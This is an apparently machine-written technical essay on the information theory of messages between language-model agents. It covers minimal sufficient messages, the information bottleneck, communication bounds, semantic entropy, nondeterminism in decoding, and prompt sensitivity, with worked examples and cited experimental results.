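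The minimum length of a message depends on what the receiver has to do with it. When the observer hears a clear or faint call from behind a door, there are eight different forecasts, and a message that supports all of them needs 3 bits. If the receiver only has to choose a room, the message needs 2 bits. For control problems with many steps, Chauhan and Bera's statistic, which combines the sender's beliefs about the receiver with the value of each response, plays a similar role.

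Real evidence is rarely so easy to group, because two different error logs will usually shift the odds of a bug by slightly different amounts and so belong in different groups. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, most probability distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. One always exists when there are finitely many possible values, but it can be nearly as large as the evidence.

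### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced the exact requirement with a trade-off. In the notation used here, the designer looks for the message rule p(m | x) that minimises

I(X;M) − β · I(M;Y)

- **I(X;M)** is the information that the message reveals about the sender's evidence, relevant or not. This is the cost.
- **I(M;Y)** is the information that the message gives about the target. This is the benefit.
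- **β** sets the exchange rate: the number of bits about the evidence that the designer will accept for one bit about the target.

When β is 0, the best message is the same whatever the sender has seen. As β grows, the best message keeps finer distinctions. In the four-room case with β = 3, where a lower score is better, silence scores 0, naming the side of the building scores 1 − 3 = −2, naming the room scores 2 − 6 = −4, and naming both the room and the wall colour scores 5 − 6 = −1. The observer should therefore name only the room. Mentioning the wall colour adds 3 bits to the message and has no benefit at any β.

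The noisy call gives a less obvious result:

| Report | I(X;M) | I(M;Y) | Receiver finds the casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door, always | 2 bits | 0.51 bits | 65% |
| The door if the call is clear, otherwise "unclear" | 2 bits | 0.69 bits | 57.5% |
| The door and whether the call is clear | 3 bits | 0.73 bits | 65% |

When two reports carry the same amount of information about what the sender observed, the one that stays vague about faint calls scores higher under the bottleneck, even though the receiver then finds the casualty less often. This happens because I(M;Y) measures how well the receiver can forecast Y under log loss, not how often it picks the right room. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that researchers first chose mutual information by intuition and found its connection with log loss later. A designer who cares about the choice of room should make the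 best choice the target Y, and then the plain report of the door is minimal.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best rule. The probability of sending m after seeing x is proportional to

p(m) · exp(−β · D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast from the evidence x and the forecast from the message m. Evidence with the same implications therefore gets the same mix of messages. To use the formula, a designer needs the joint probabilities of evidence and target, just as for a proof of sufficiency. Showing that a rule is *not* minimal takes less. It's enough to find two pieces of evidence with the same implications that the sender reports in distinguishably different ways.

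*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists studies that apply the bottleneck to parts of human vocabularies, such as colour terms and tense markers, with a penalty on the information between meanings and words. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) applies it to learned messages between agents, with the reward as the target. But we can't tell from a theoretical optimum how close real agents come to it. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language-model agents that had to invent a code usually ended up with a lookup table, with one entry per message, rather than a code built from reusable parts.

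### Meaning, entropy and tokens

Suppose the observer knows ten ways of reporting each room, such as "The casualty is in room 3" and "Go to room 3", and picks one at random. This raises the entropy of the message by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from 2 bits to 5.3. The wording doesn't depend on anything the observer saw, so I(X;M) is still 2 bits. Tishby and colleagues likewise separate the entropy of the codewords from I(X;M), and remark that one doesn't normally want to minimise the entropy.

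So "minimal" can refer to three different quantities, and a message can be minimal by one measure and wasteful by another:

| What the observer sends | I(X;M) | H(M) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room, always in the same few words | 2 bits | 2 bits | about 3 |
| The room, in one of ten wordings | 2 bits | 5.3 bits | 3 to 10 |
| The room, inside a fixed 50-token sentence | 2 bits | 2 bits | 50 |
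| One code word for each pair of room and colour | 5 bits | 5 bits | 1 |

The shortest message in the table is the only one that isn't minimal in meaning. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, which is more than enough to include the wall colour.

Xie and colleagues require a compressed message to have lower entropy than the context it came from. An observer with ten wordings fails this test even though it leaves out the walls, because its message has 5.3 bits of entropy and its evidence has only 5. For free text, I(X;M) is a better measure of minimal meaning because harmless paraphrase doesn't raise it. It does rise, as it should, if the sender's choice of words depends on irrelevant evidence, for instance if the sender writes more urgently when the walls are red.

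### When the sender doesn't know the question

An agent often has to report before it knows what its teammate needs. Communication complexity, the study of how many bits parties must exchange to compute something together, models this situation with a standard problem called INDEX. One party holds a table of K yes-or-no entries, and the other knows which entry matters.

If the table holder must speak first and the receiver must always be right, the message needs K bits. There are 2^K possible tables. With fewer than 2^K messages, two tables would share a message, and the receiver would be wrong about one of them whenever it needed an entry where they differ.

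Allowing some errors doesn't help much. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a short proof, which it uses to bound the memory that language models need. It runs as follows:

1. Let every entry be an independent coin toss, and suppose the receiver gets each entry wrong with probability at most ε (below ½).
2. By Fano's inequality, which links errors to uncertainty, at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty about each entry remain after the message. Here h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.
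3. The message has therefore supplied at least 1 − h(ε) bits about each entry. The entries are independent, so these amounts add up to at least K(1 − h(ε)).
4. A message of ℓ bits can't carry more than ℓ bits of information, so ℓ is at least K(1 − h(ε)).

For a table of 64 entries, the bound is about 59 bits with a 1% error rate and 34 bits with a 10% error rate. If the other party asks first, it needs log₂ K bits, rounded up, to name the entry, and the table holder needs 1 bit to answer. The total is 7 bits for 64 entries and 11 for 1,024. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) use INDEX to show how much harder communication becomes when only one party may speak.

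Minimality therefore depends on whether the question comes before the message. A single bit is enough if the sender already knows the question, but otherwise the minimal sufficient message is the whole table. An agent's long report may already be minimal if the agent didn't know the question when it wrote the report.

### The lookup test

Chu and Shen's lookup test, with its error code and table, is an instance of INDEX. They ran a version with smaller tables, 50 with 16 entries and 50 with 64, and let the agents deliver at most 64 tokens in total. In the "E017=1" format, a complete table takes 124 tokens for 16 entries and 460 for 64, so neither size fits within the limit.

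When the agent with the table had to go first, a program sent seven rows, the most that would fit. The requested row was among them in 29 of the 100 cases, and the model that read the rows answered 74 correctly. Exactly half the entries in each table were "yes", so the seven rows could improve the model's guesses about the other rows. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly.

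To check that the benefit came from the hidden question, Chu and Shen repeated the test with the code known to everybody. Both methods then scored 100 out of 100. They define D(64) as the reduction in log loss from asking first when the code is private, minus the reduction when it is public. For Qwen3.5-27B, D(64) was 0.484 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.421 to 0.548.

The gap is mostly due to the message format, not the INDEX bound. A table of 64 entries contains at most 64 bits, but the "E017=1" notation uses about 7 tokens for each. In hexadecimal, the complete table and the code together take 28 to 33 tokens. On a subset of 25 tables of each size, Qwen3.5-27B answered every case correctly with the hexadecimal table, so asking first no longer had an advantage. The advantage returned when the tables were too large to fit within the token limit. With 1,024 entries and a limit of 64 tokens,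 the model answered 18 of 25 cases correctly from a partial table and all 25 when the other agent asked first.

A protocol that delivers fewer tokens doesn't necessarily require less computation. In the original format, asking first delivered 28 tokens on average, while sending rows delivered 61. But asking first takes three model calls and sending rows takes one. Qwen3.5-27B processed 12,203 tokens per case when asking first, compared with 4,680 when sending rows.

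The theorem also can't guarantee that agents will ask. Gemma-4-E4B got 35 of 50 cases right with the question-first protocol and 37 with the fixed rows. The code never arrived in 32 of the 50 exchanges, nearly always because the agent sent an empty message. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right row arrived.

### How much a summary keeps

These tests use tables with a known number of bits, but for documents that number is unknown. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information summaries keep. In its set-up, a small language model summarizes a long document for a given question, and a larger model answers from the summary alone.

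For a given question, the small model wrote 20 summaries of each of 20 documents. A language model then computed the probability of each summary's exact text given its own document, and its average probability across all 20 documents. The estimate of I(X;M) is the base-2 logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over all the summaries. If every summary is equally probable given any of the documents, the ratio is always 1 and the estimate is 0 bits. If each summary is probable only given its own document, the ratio is always 20 and the estimate is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, the maximum.

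Larger models wrote shorter and better summaries. Summaries from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 led to 1.6 times the accuracy of those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, were 4.6 times as concise, and conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token. The last two figures imply that the total information rose by only about a fifth, so most of the improvement per token came from cutting words. Asking the models for 3, 6 or 9 sentences hardly changed the accuracy or the estimated information. On a collection of web pages, the estimated information also tracked how well another model could predict the answers. Its correlation with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was −0.84.

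He et al. treat a higher I(X;M) as better, whereas the bottleneck objective penalizes it. These are compatible here because the models were prompted for only what the question required, so what a good model kept was mostly relevant. But the estimate is a weak test of sufficiency or minimality. Among 20 patient records, a summary that gave only the patient's name could reach the full 4.3 bits without helping to answer the question. The largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models did reach this ceiling on patient records, and at the ceiling the estimate can't be used to tell better summaries from worse ones.

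The types of failure are more informative about sufficiency. Of the failed summaries, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out details that the answer required, so nearly two thirds of the failures were omissions.

### A lower bound on tokens

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, prove a minimum for the expected number of tokens L in any notation:

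E[L] ≥ (H(Y | x) − h(δ) − δ · log₂(n − 1)) / κ

Here x is the question, n is the number of possible answers, δ is the permitted error rate, and κ is the most information about the answer that a single token can add to what came before it. The numerator, which comes from Fano's inequality, is the information needed to answer with the required accuracy. If the numerator is negative, the bound is zero.

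For the four rooms, with x as the receiver's own view and an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 2 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 1.90 bits. If no token can add more than half a bit, κ is 0.5 and the message needs at least 3.8 tokens on average. If one token can name the room, κ is 2 and the bound falls to 0.95 tokens. A better notation raises κ, but the bound doesn't determine how far κ can rise.

The bound is of little use for the benchmarks in the same paper. A mathematics problem determines its own answer, so H(Y | x) is zero and so is the bound. The tokens in such a solution are used for computation, not to supply missing evidence. Pei and colleagues had language models invent compact notations for their reasoning and kept those that gave correct answers in few tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B's token count fell from 878 to 257 and its accuracy from 87.2% to 86.8%. On harder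 problems from the AIME competition, its token count fell from 4,234 to 2,361 and its accuracy from 46.1% to 43.7%. Ordinary prose clearly contains unnecessary tokens, but we can't calculate how many from the theorem alone.

### Does text discard most of what an agent knows?

Some researchers want agents to exchange internal activations instead of written messages. These activations are mainly hidden states, the lists of thousands of numbers that a model computes at each token. The researchers argue that turning hidden states into words loses most of the information.

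Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, calculate an upper limit on the information a message can carry. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^K messages of K tokens, so the entropy of a message is at most K · log₂ V. For V of about 150,000 and K = 64, the limit is roughly 1,101 bits, however much information the hidden states contain. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, compares 15 to 17 bits for a token with more than 40,000 for a single hidden state, but acknowledges that a message of many tokens can carry more.

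Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also argue from capacity in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Under an assumption about how hidden states encode meaning, they prove that text needs on the order of d · m / log V tokens to express m hidden states of d numbers each without loss. From this they calculate that hidden states can be 235.7, 377.1 or 471.4 times as efficient as text for three sizes of Qwen3. The smallest figure follows if each of the 2,560 numbers in a state can take three distinguishable values, so that a state carries about 4,060 bits, compared with 17.2 bits for a token.

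The arithmetic is right, but it only shows that text can't reproduce the hidden states, and the receiver doesn't need to reproduce them. The relevant loss is I(Y;U|S,M), the information about the target that the message leaves out, and a message well within the limit can reduce it to zero. Even the table with 1,024 entries, plus 10 bits for the code, would fit into 1,101 bits with a perfect encoding.

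A hidden state also cannot contain any evidence that the sender didn't read. The model computes it from the tokens in its context, so those tokens already contain everything the state could reveal about the target. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, every agent receives the original question, so an ideal receiver would need no message. If activations help, they do so by saving the receiver computation or by being easier for it to use.

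Agents sometimes do better when they send hidden states instead of text. Peng and colleagues converted the hidden states of a message's last 64 tokens into a form that the next agent could read as input. With Qwen3-4B, this averaged 82.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 78.9% for text. But sending more data didn't reliably raise the score. Zou and colleagues' method sends far more, passing on stored results from every layer of the model. In Peng and colleagues' tests with OLMo3-7B-Think, it averaged 55.1%, compared with 73.9% for text. When Peng and colleagues doubled the number of states their own method sends, from 64 to 128, Qwen3-4B scored lower on all five benchmarks.

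In one case study, a planner wrote a 185-token diagnosis, and a critic received only the hidden states of its last 16 tokens. The critic mentioned "koilonychia", a word that doesn't occur in those 16 tokens. The full plan mentioned flat nails, for which Peng and colleagues call koilonychia the more precise medical term. The hidden states had carried over information from the earlier text, but the text hadn't lost it, since a receiver with the whole plan would have had it too.

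### Why the shortest message is fragile

Suppose the observer encodes the four rooms as 00, 01, 10 and 11. No fixed-length code for four rooms can be shorter, but every error turns one valid message into another, so the receiver can't notice it. If each bit flips with probability 1%, the receiver gets the right room 98.0% of the time. The observer could instead use the code words 00000, 01011, 10101 and 11110, which differ from one another in at least three places. If one bit flips, the result is still closer to the word the observer sent than to any other, so the receiver can correct the error. This raises the success rate to 99.9% but makes the message two and a half times as long.

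Natural language does the same thing less systematically. If the observer writes "Room 3, on the east side" and a slip turns the 3 into a 1, the message contradicts itself and the receiver can ask again. If the slip turns the 3 into a 4, the receiver won't notice, because Room 4 is also on the east side. The room number already implies the side, so stating it adds no information about the evidence, and the message stays minimal in meaning. Minimality and reliability therefore conflict mainly over length. Dense formats are more vulnerable to errors. If a sender drops one row from an "E017=1" table, the receiver loses one entry, but if it drops a digit from the hexadecimal version, every later entry shifts.

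Sometimes a useful check does require an extra fact. A message that tells an executor to edit a certain file might add that the file contains a function for parsing dates. The executor doesn't need this fact to open the file, but can use it to detect a wrong file name.

Repetition is the simplest form of redundancy. If three copies of an answer are each independently wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. Pei and colleagues use a standard bound that limits the error to 1.1% with 25 copies. Their system also chooses between terse and redundant notations depending on how hard the question is. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B was right 40.9% of the time with one round and 182 tokens, and 49.2% of the time with three rounds and 565 tokens. The extra rounds added reasoning as well as checks, so redundancy may explain only part of the improvement.

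Compressed messages can still be robust. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, trained agents to send messages that reduce uncertainty about future states. They tested the agents on channels that lose data and report that performance stayed high under significant compression. Engineers often remove useless detail and then add redundancy designed for the errors they expect, which works well when they know how the channel fails. Software normally delivers text between agents intact, so the errors that matter arise when a model writes or reads the message. If one model writes several copies of a message, they may all contain the same mistake.

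## Random decoding and prompt sensitivity

In the second premise of their survey, Chen and colleagues attribute the "unbounded variability" of language-model messages to random decoding and prompt sensitivity. These are separate problems. With random decoding, the same message rule can produce different messages from the same evidence, whereas changing the prompt changes the sender's message rule.

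### From token probabilities to a noisy channel

Each time the model runs, it computes a score z_i for every token in its vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the observer has written "The casualty is in room", and at a temperature T of 1 the next token is "3" with probability 0.6, "4" with probability 0.3 and "1" with probability 0.1. At T = 0.5 these probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely token. At T = 0 the program always takes that token, which is called greedy decoding.

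Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example these are "3" and "4", so the program can no longer draw "1".

The probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the evidence and the tokens before it:

p(m | x) = Π_t p(m_t | m_1, …, m_{t−1}, x)

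In information theory, the message rule is a noisy channel, which takes in a piece of evidence and puts out a random message with definite probabilities. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can't have more than about 332 bits of entropy, so the variability is bounded. That bound is too high to be useful, but the entropy of the text doesn't determine how well the team does.

Suppose the observer in the four-room case names the right room 95% of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random. An ideal receiver gives the named room a probability of 0.95 and each of the others about 0.017. Its remaining uncertainty is

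H(Y|M) = h(0.05) + 0.05 · log₂ 3 ≈ 0.37 bits

where h(0.05) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. The message therefore carries about 1.63 of the 2 bits. A receiver that enters the named room finds the casualty 95% of the time. The randomness has a cost, but an analyst who knows the rule can calculate it in advance.

Control theory has long allowed for randomness. Witsenhausen's downstream controller observes the state through Gaussian noise, every observation in a Dec-POMDP has a probability, and Chauhan and Bera's theorem on message content lets the sender choose at random. In their survey, Chen and colleagues themselves list noise among the conditions that classical team theory models, and they represent a language model's message as a draw from a distribution p(m | s, a), given a state s and an action a.

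An ideal team does not need random messages. If the receiver's behaviour is fixed, a random rule does exactly as well as the average of the non-random rules it mixes, so at least one of them does at least as well. But random messages can still have a guarantee.

### Variation in words and variation in meaning

Let C be the meaning of a message, such as the room it names. If every message has one clear meaning, the variability that remains once the evidence is fixed splits into two parts:

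H(M|X) = H(C|X) + H(M|C,X)

The first part is variation in meaning and the second is variation in wording. If the observer with the 5% error rate also picks one of ten wordings at random, the first part is 0.37 bits and the second is 3.32 bits. So about 90% of the variability is harmless paraphrase.

Semantic entropy estimates the part that matters. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to find questions on which a model gives arbitrary answers. (Three of them had proposed an earlier version in 2023.) It takes three steps:

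1. **Sample.** Put the same question to the model several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.
2. **Cluster.** Put two answers in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. A program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, and a language model (here GPT-3.5) judges whether one answer implies the other.
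3. **Compute the entropy of the groups.** With p(c | x) as the probability of group c,

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · log p(c | x)

A group's probability is calculated from the token probabilities of its members. If the model's provider doesn't reveal these, the share of samples that fall in the group works about as well.

Suppose seven of ten sampled messages name room 3, two name room 4 and one names room 1, all in different words. Treating every string as a separate outcome gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. Semantic entropy, which groups messages by meaning, gives 1.16 bits.

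Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to test how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691.

For a sender, SE(x) is the variation in meaning for one piece of evidence, and its average over all the evidence is H(C|X). A low value doesn't show that the messages are informative. An observer that writes "room 1" whatever it sees has a semantic entropy of zero. To find how much of the evidence gets through, an analyst must also measure how much the meaning varies across different evidence:

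I(X;C) = H(C) − H(C|X)

Messages between agents often make several claims, and two messages may agree on some but not others. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this problem in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of fresh answers to those questions. Comparing whole biographies would have mixed uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about which facts to mention. In messages between agents, though, the choice of facts can matter as much as their accuracy.

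### Grouping errors and unseen meanings

Semantic entropy is useful only if the answers are grouped well. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the year in which a television service started and others gave the exact date. The program put them in separate groups and therefore treated the model as uncertain, although the difference probably didn't matter for the question. Two messages can be equivalent for one decision and different for another, so an analyst applying semantic entropy to messages needs to choose the target first, as with sufficiency.

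A language model that groups answers by meaning can also split one meaning into two groups, which makes the sender look less consistent, or merge two meanings, which makes it look more consistent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found such grouping about 94% accurate on short factual questions, with most errors involving wordy refusals to answer. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This makes the groups easier to inspect and performs competitively with the original method.

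Ten samples also tend to miss rare meanings, which makes the estimated semantic entropy too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. In the example with seven, two and one messages, only one of the ten messages had a meaning that no other message shared, which suggests that about 10% of the probability belongs to meanings that have not appeared.

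McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100. On biomedical questions, their correction reduced the mean squared error by more than half for all five models they tested. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it reduced the error by about a third.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If the observer's 5% errors were independent, the receiver could ask for a second message, and two reports that named the same room would be right 99.9% of the time. But a model that misreads its evidence once may misread it the same way again.

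In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. On the repeated errors its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than chance and sometimes worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

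Semantic entropy showed the same weakness in other tests. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because models often state these misconceptions confidently. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training models to be helpful to users, which can make their answers much more alike. In one of its tests, all the samples had the same meaning for 79% of questions. Semantic entropy is zero in such cases, whether the answer is right or wrong.

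In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights and questions the same. Reasoning made errors rarer, with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right falling from 37% to 14% on average. But in all ten comparisons, it also made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. So a team gets fewer wrong messages from a reasoning sender, but repeating the question is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

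A second model may help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on one model's hidden states. Adding a second model's hidden states improved the detection of repeated errors in all 16 comparisons. *CoE* (2026) points out that semantic entropy within each model can also miss disagreement across a team. If one agent always names room 3 and another always names room 4, both have a semantic entropy of zero, but at least one is wrong.

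### Why temperature zero can give different messages

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should remove the randomness because the program always takes the most likely token.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds many numbers for each token, and a small difference can reverse the order of the two most likely tokens.

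Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) why the order of the additions changes from one request to the next. A server processes requests from several users together as a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same batch gives the same result every time, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

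The company's researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference affected the level of detail but not correctness. After the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

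Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect of the number format. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps far fewer digits than the 32-bit format FP32. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the results were:

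| | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 answers whose text differed between set-ups | over 90% | 2.2% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on MATH-500 | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 0 |

On MATH-500, nearly all the texts differed, but accuracy hardly changed. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. A small shift in word probabilities can change the text. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

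Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits for each calculation, which keeps the share of differing answers below 3.4% and uses 34% less memory than full FP32. A later fix, in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), reduces disagreement between number formats and adds less than 4% delay with small batches, but it does not guarantee identical outputs. A different processor model, driver or software library can also change the results, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against forcing models to be deterministic.

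With deterministic decoding, the sender always produces the same message from the same prompt. The RGMComm bound requires one fixed label per observation. Deterministic decoding would meet this condition, but only if the rest of the prompt, including the log of past messages and actions, also stayed the same.

### A new prompt is a new message rule

Rewriting the instructions or switching to a new version of the model replaces the message rule p(m | x) with another rule, q(m | x). A different history can be treated the same way, unless the analyst counts it as part of the evidence. Semantic entropy with a fixed prompt does not detect such changes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classifies uncertainty measures by what they vary. Standard semantic entropy varies only the random draw, while some other methods also rewrite the input.

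The standard measure of how far apart two rules are is the total variation distance. For a given piece of evidence x, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ_m |p(m | x) − q(m | x)|

It is 0 if the rules are identical and 1 if they never produce the same message. If the receiver's behaviour stays the same and its loss always lies between a and b, then the expected loss changes by at most

(b − a) · TV(p, q)

with the distance averaged over the evidence. To see why, think of a change of rule as moving probability from some messages to others. The total amount moved is TV. In the worst case, every message that becomes more likely has the highest loss, b, and every message that becomes less likely has the lowest, a.

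Suppose a new prompt raises the observer's error rate from 5% to 20%, with the errors still spread evenly over the other rooms. The total variation distance between the old and new message distributions is 0.15. If entering a wrong room has a loss of 1 and entering the right room a loss of 0, the receiver's expected loss can rise by at most 0.15, and it rises by exactly that much if the receiver always enters the named room.

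The bound can also be useless. If the old prompt leads to "Room 3" and the new one to "The casualty is in room 3", the two rules never produce the same string, so the distance is 1 and the bound permits any change in the loss. If the receiver responds only to meaning, the analyst can instead calculate the distance between the probabilities of meanings, which is 0 in this example. That assumption needs testing, because receivers made more mistakes on three of four benchmarks when Xie and colleagues relabelled standard field names without changing the content.

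Even rounding differences can add up over a long message. Thinking Machines Lab compared two implementations of the same model, one that writes text and one that computes training updates. In a stable run, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. If this is an average per token in nats, a 20-token message has a total divergence of 0.02, and Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), limits the total variation distance to 0.1. For 500 tokens, the limit is 0.5. These are upper limits, and differences in meaning may be much smaller.

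Log loss has no upper limit, so the total variation bound does not apply to it. A receiver that assumes rule q when the sender follows rule p has an extra expected log loss of

Σ_m p(m) · D( p(y | m) ‖ q(y | m) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct forecast and the receiver's forecast. If the receiver assumes a 5% error rate and the true rate is 20%, the extra loss is 0.20 bits. If the receiver assumes that the observer never makes mistakes, the loss is infinite at the first mistake.

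A new rule can greatly increase a receiver's loss even if it is as informative as the old one. Suppose a new prompt makes the observer number the rooms from east to west instead of west to east. The observer makes no mistakes under the new system, so an ideal receiver would still get 2 bits. A receiver that still assumes the old system, with its 5% error rate, gives the correct room a probability of 0.017 every time and loses 5.9 bits, compared with 2 bits if it ignored the messages.

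### How much rewording changes the answers

Researchers, including Sclar and colleagues (2023), have reported large effects of prompt wording for years. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Some scoring programs look for an exact phrase or compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Such a program may mark a right answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently.

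One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding and 12 versions of the instructions. It compared older scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the language model's scoring. The rankings of four models were also more consistent across prompts when the language model did the scoring, with an average correlation of 0.92 rather than 0.30. On MATH, the older scoring already accepted equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the language model's.

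Much of the apparent variation in average accuracy disappeared in these results, but individual answers still changed. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions overall, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. This share was 88% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, but only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, which asks difficult science questions. Average accuracy can remain stable because a new prompt corrects some answers and makes others wrong. An agent that depends on a particular message is still affected if the new prompt makes that message wrong.

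Some of the changes may not be due to the prompts. Each comparison used greedy decoding, which can give different answers on different runs even with the same prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examines the related question of whether the ranking of prompts stays the same under random decoding and a different choice of test questions. An experimenter would have to run every prompt several times to separate the effect of the prompts from the variation between runs.

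Changes that go beyond phrasing can still have large effects. Althoubi cites a 2026 experiment by Ding that shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, which suggests that the model had often chosen an option for its position rather than its content. Ding's data came from separate runs by students, and nobody had recorded the exact model versions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

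Changing a model's settings can also change what its answer implies, even when the wording of the task stays the same. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning mode was off but an incorrect one when it was on. A receiver that had learned to trust confident messages with the mode off would therefore do worse after someone switched it on. Operators may not know which setting is active. Althoubi describes how another researcher, Bahuguna, tried to switch the reasoning mode of a hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it.

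### Bounds within one set-up and across set-ups

Once the model, prompt, decoding settings and computing environment are fixed, the sender follows a definite rule for producing messages. The variation in their meaning then has a limit, so "unbounded variability" is the wrong description. An analyst can estimate the resulting error rate from samples.

The premise is much stronger when the set-up can change. No useful bound can cover every possible prompt, because a prompt could instruct the observer to name a wrong room every time. Nobody has proved a bound for current language models that covers only reasonable rewordings, either. In Hua and colleagues' checks, 27% of the questions had at least one change in correctness across the 12 prompts, so switching between any two of those prompts could change accuracy on the full set of questions by at most 27 percentage points. A prompt they didn't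 test might change it by more.

Each message also changes the agents' set-up by adding to the history in the next prompt. If the analyst treats this history as part of the evidence, a single message rule applies again, but the analyst must then describe how the sender responds to every history it may encounter. According to the survey's third premise, the team cannot tolerate the remaining variation over a long task. Whether this is true depends on how errors build up from one step to the next.

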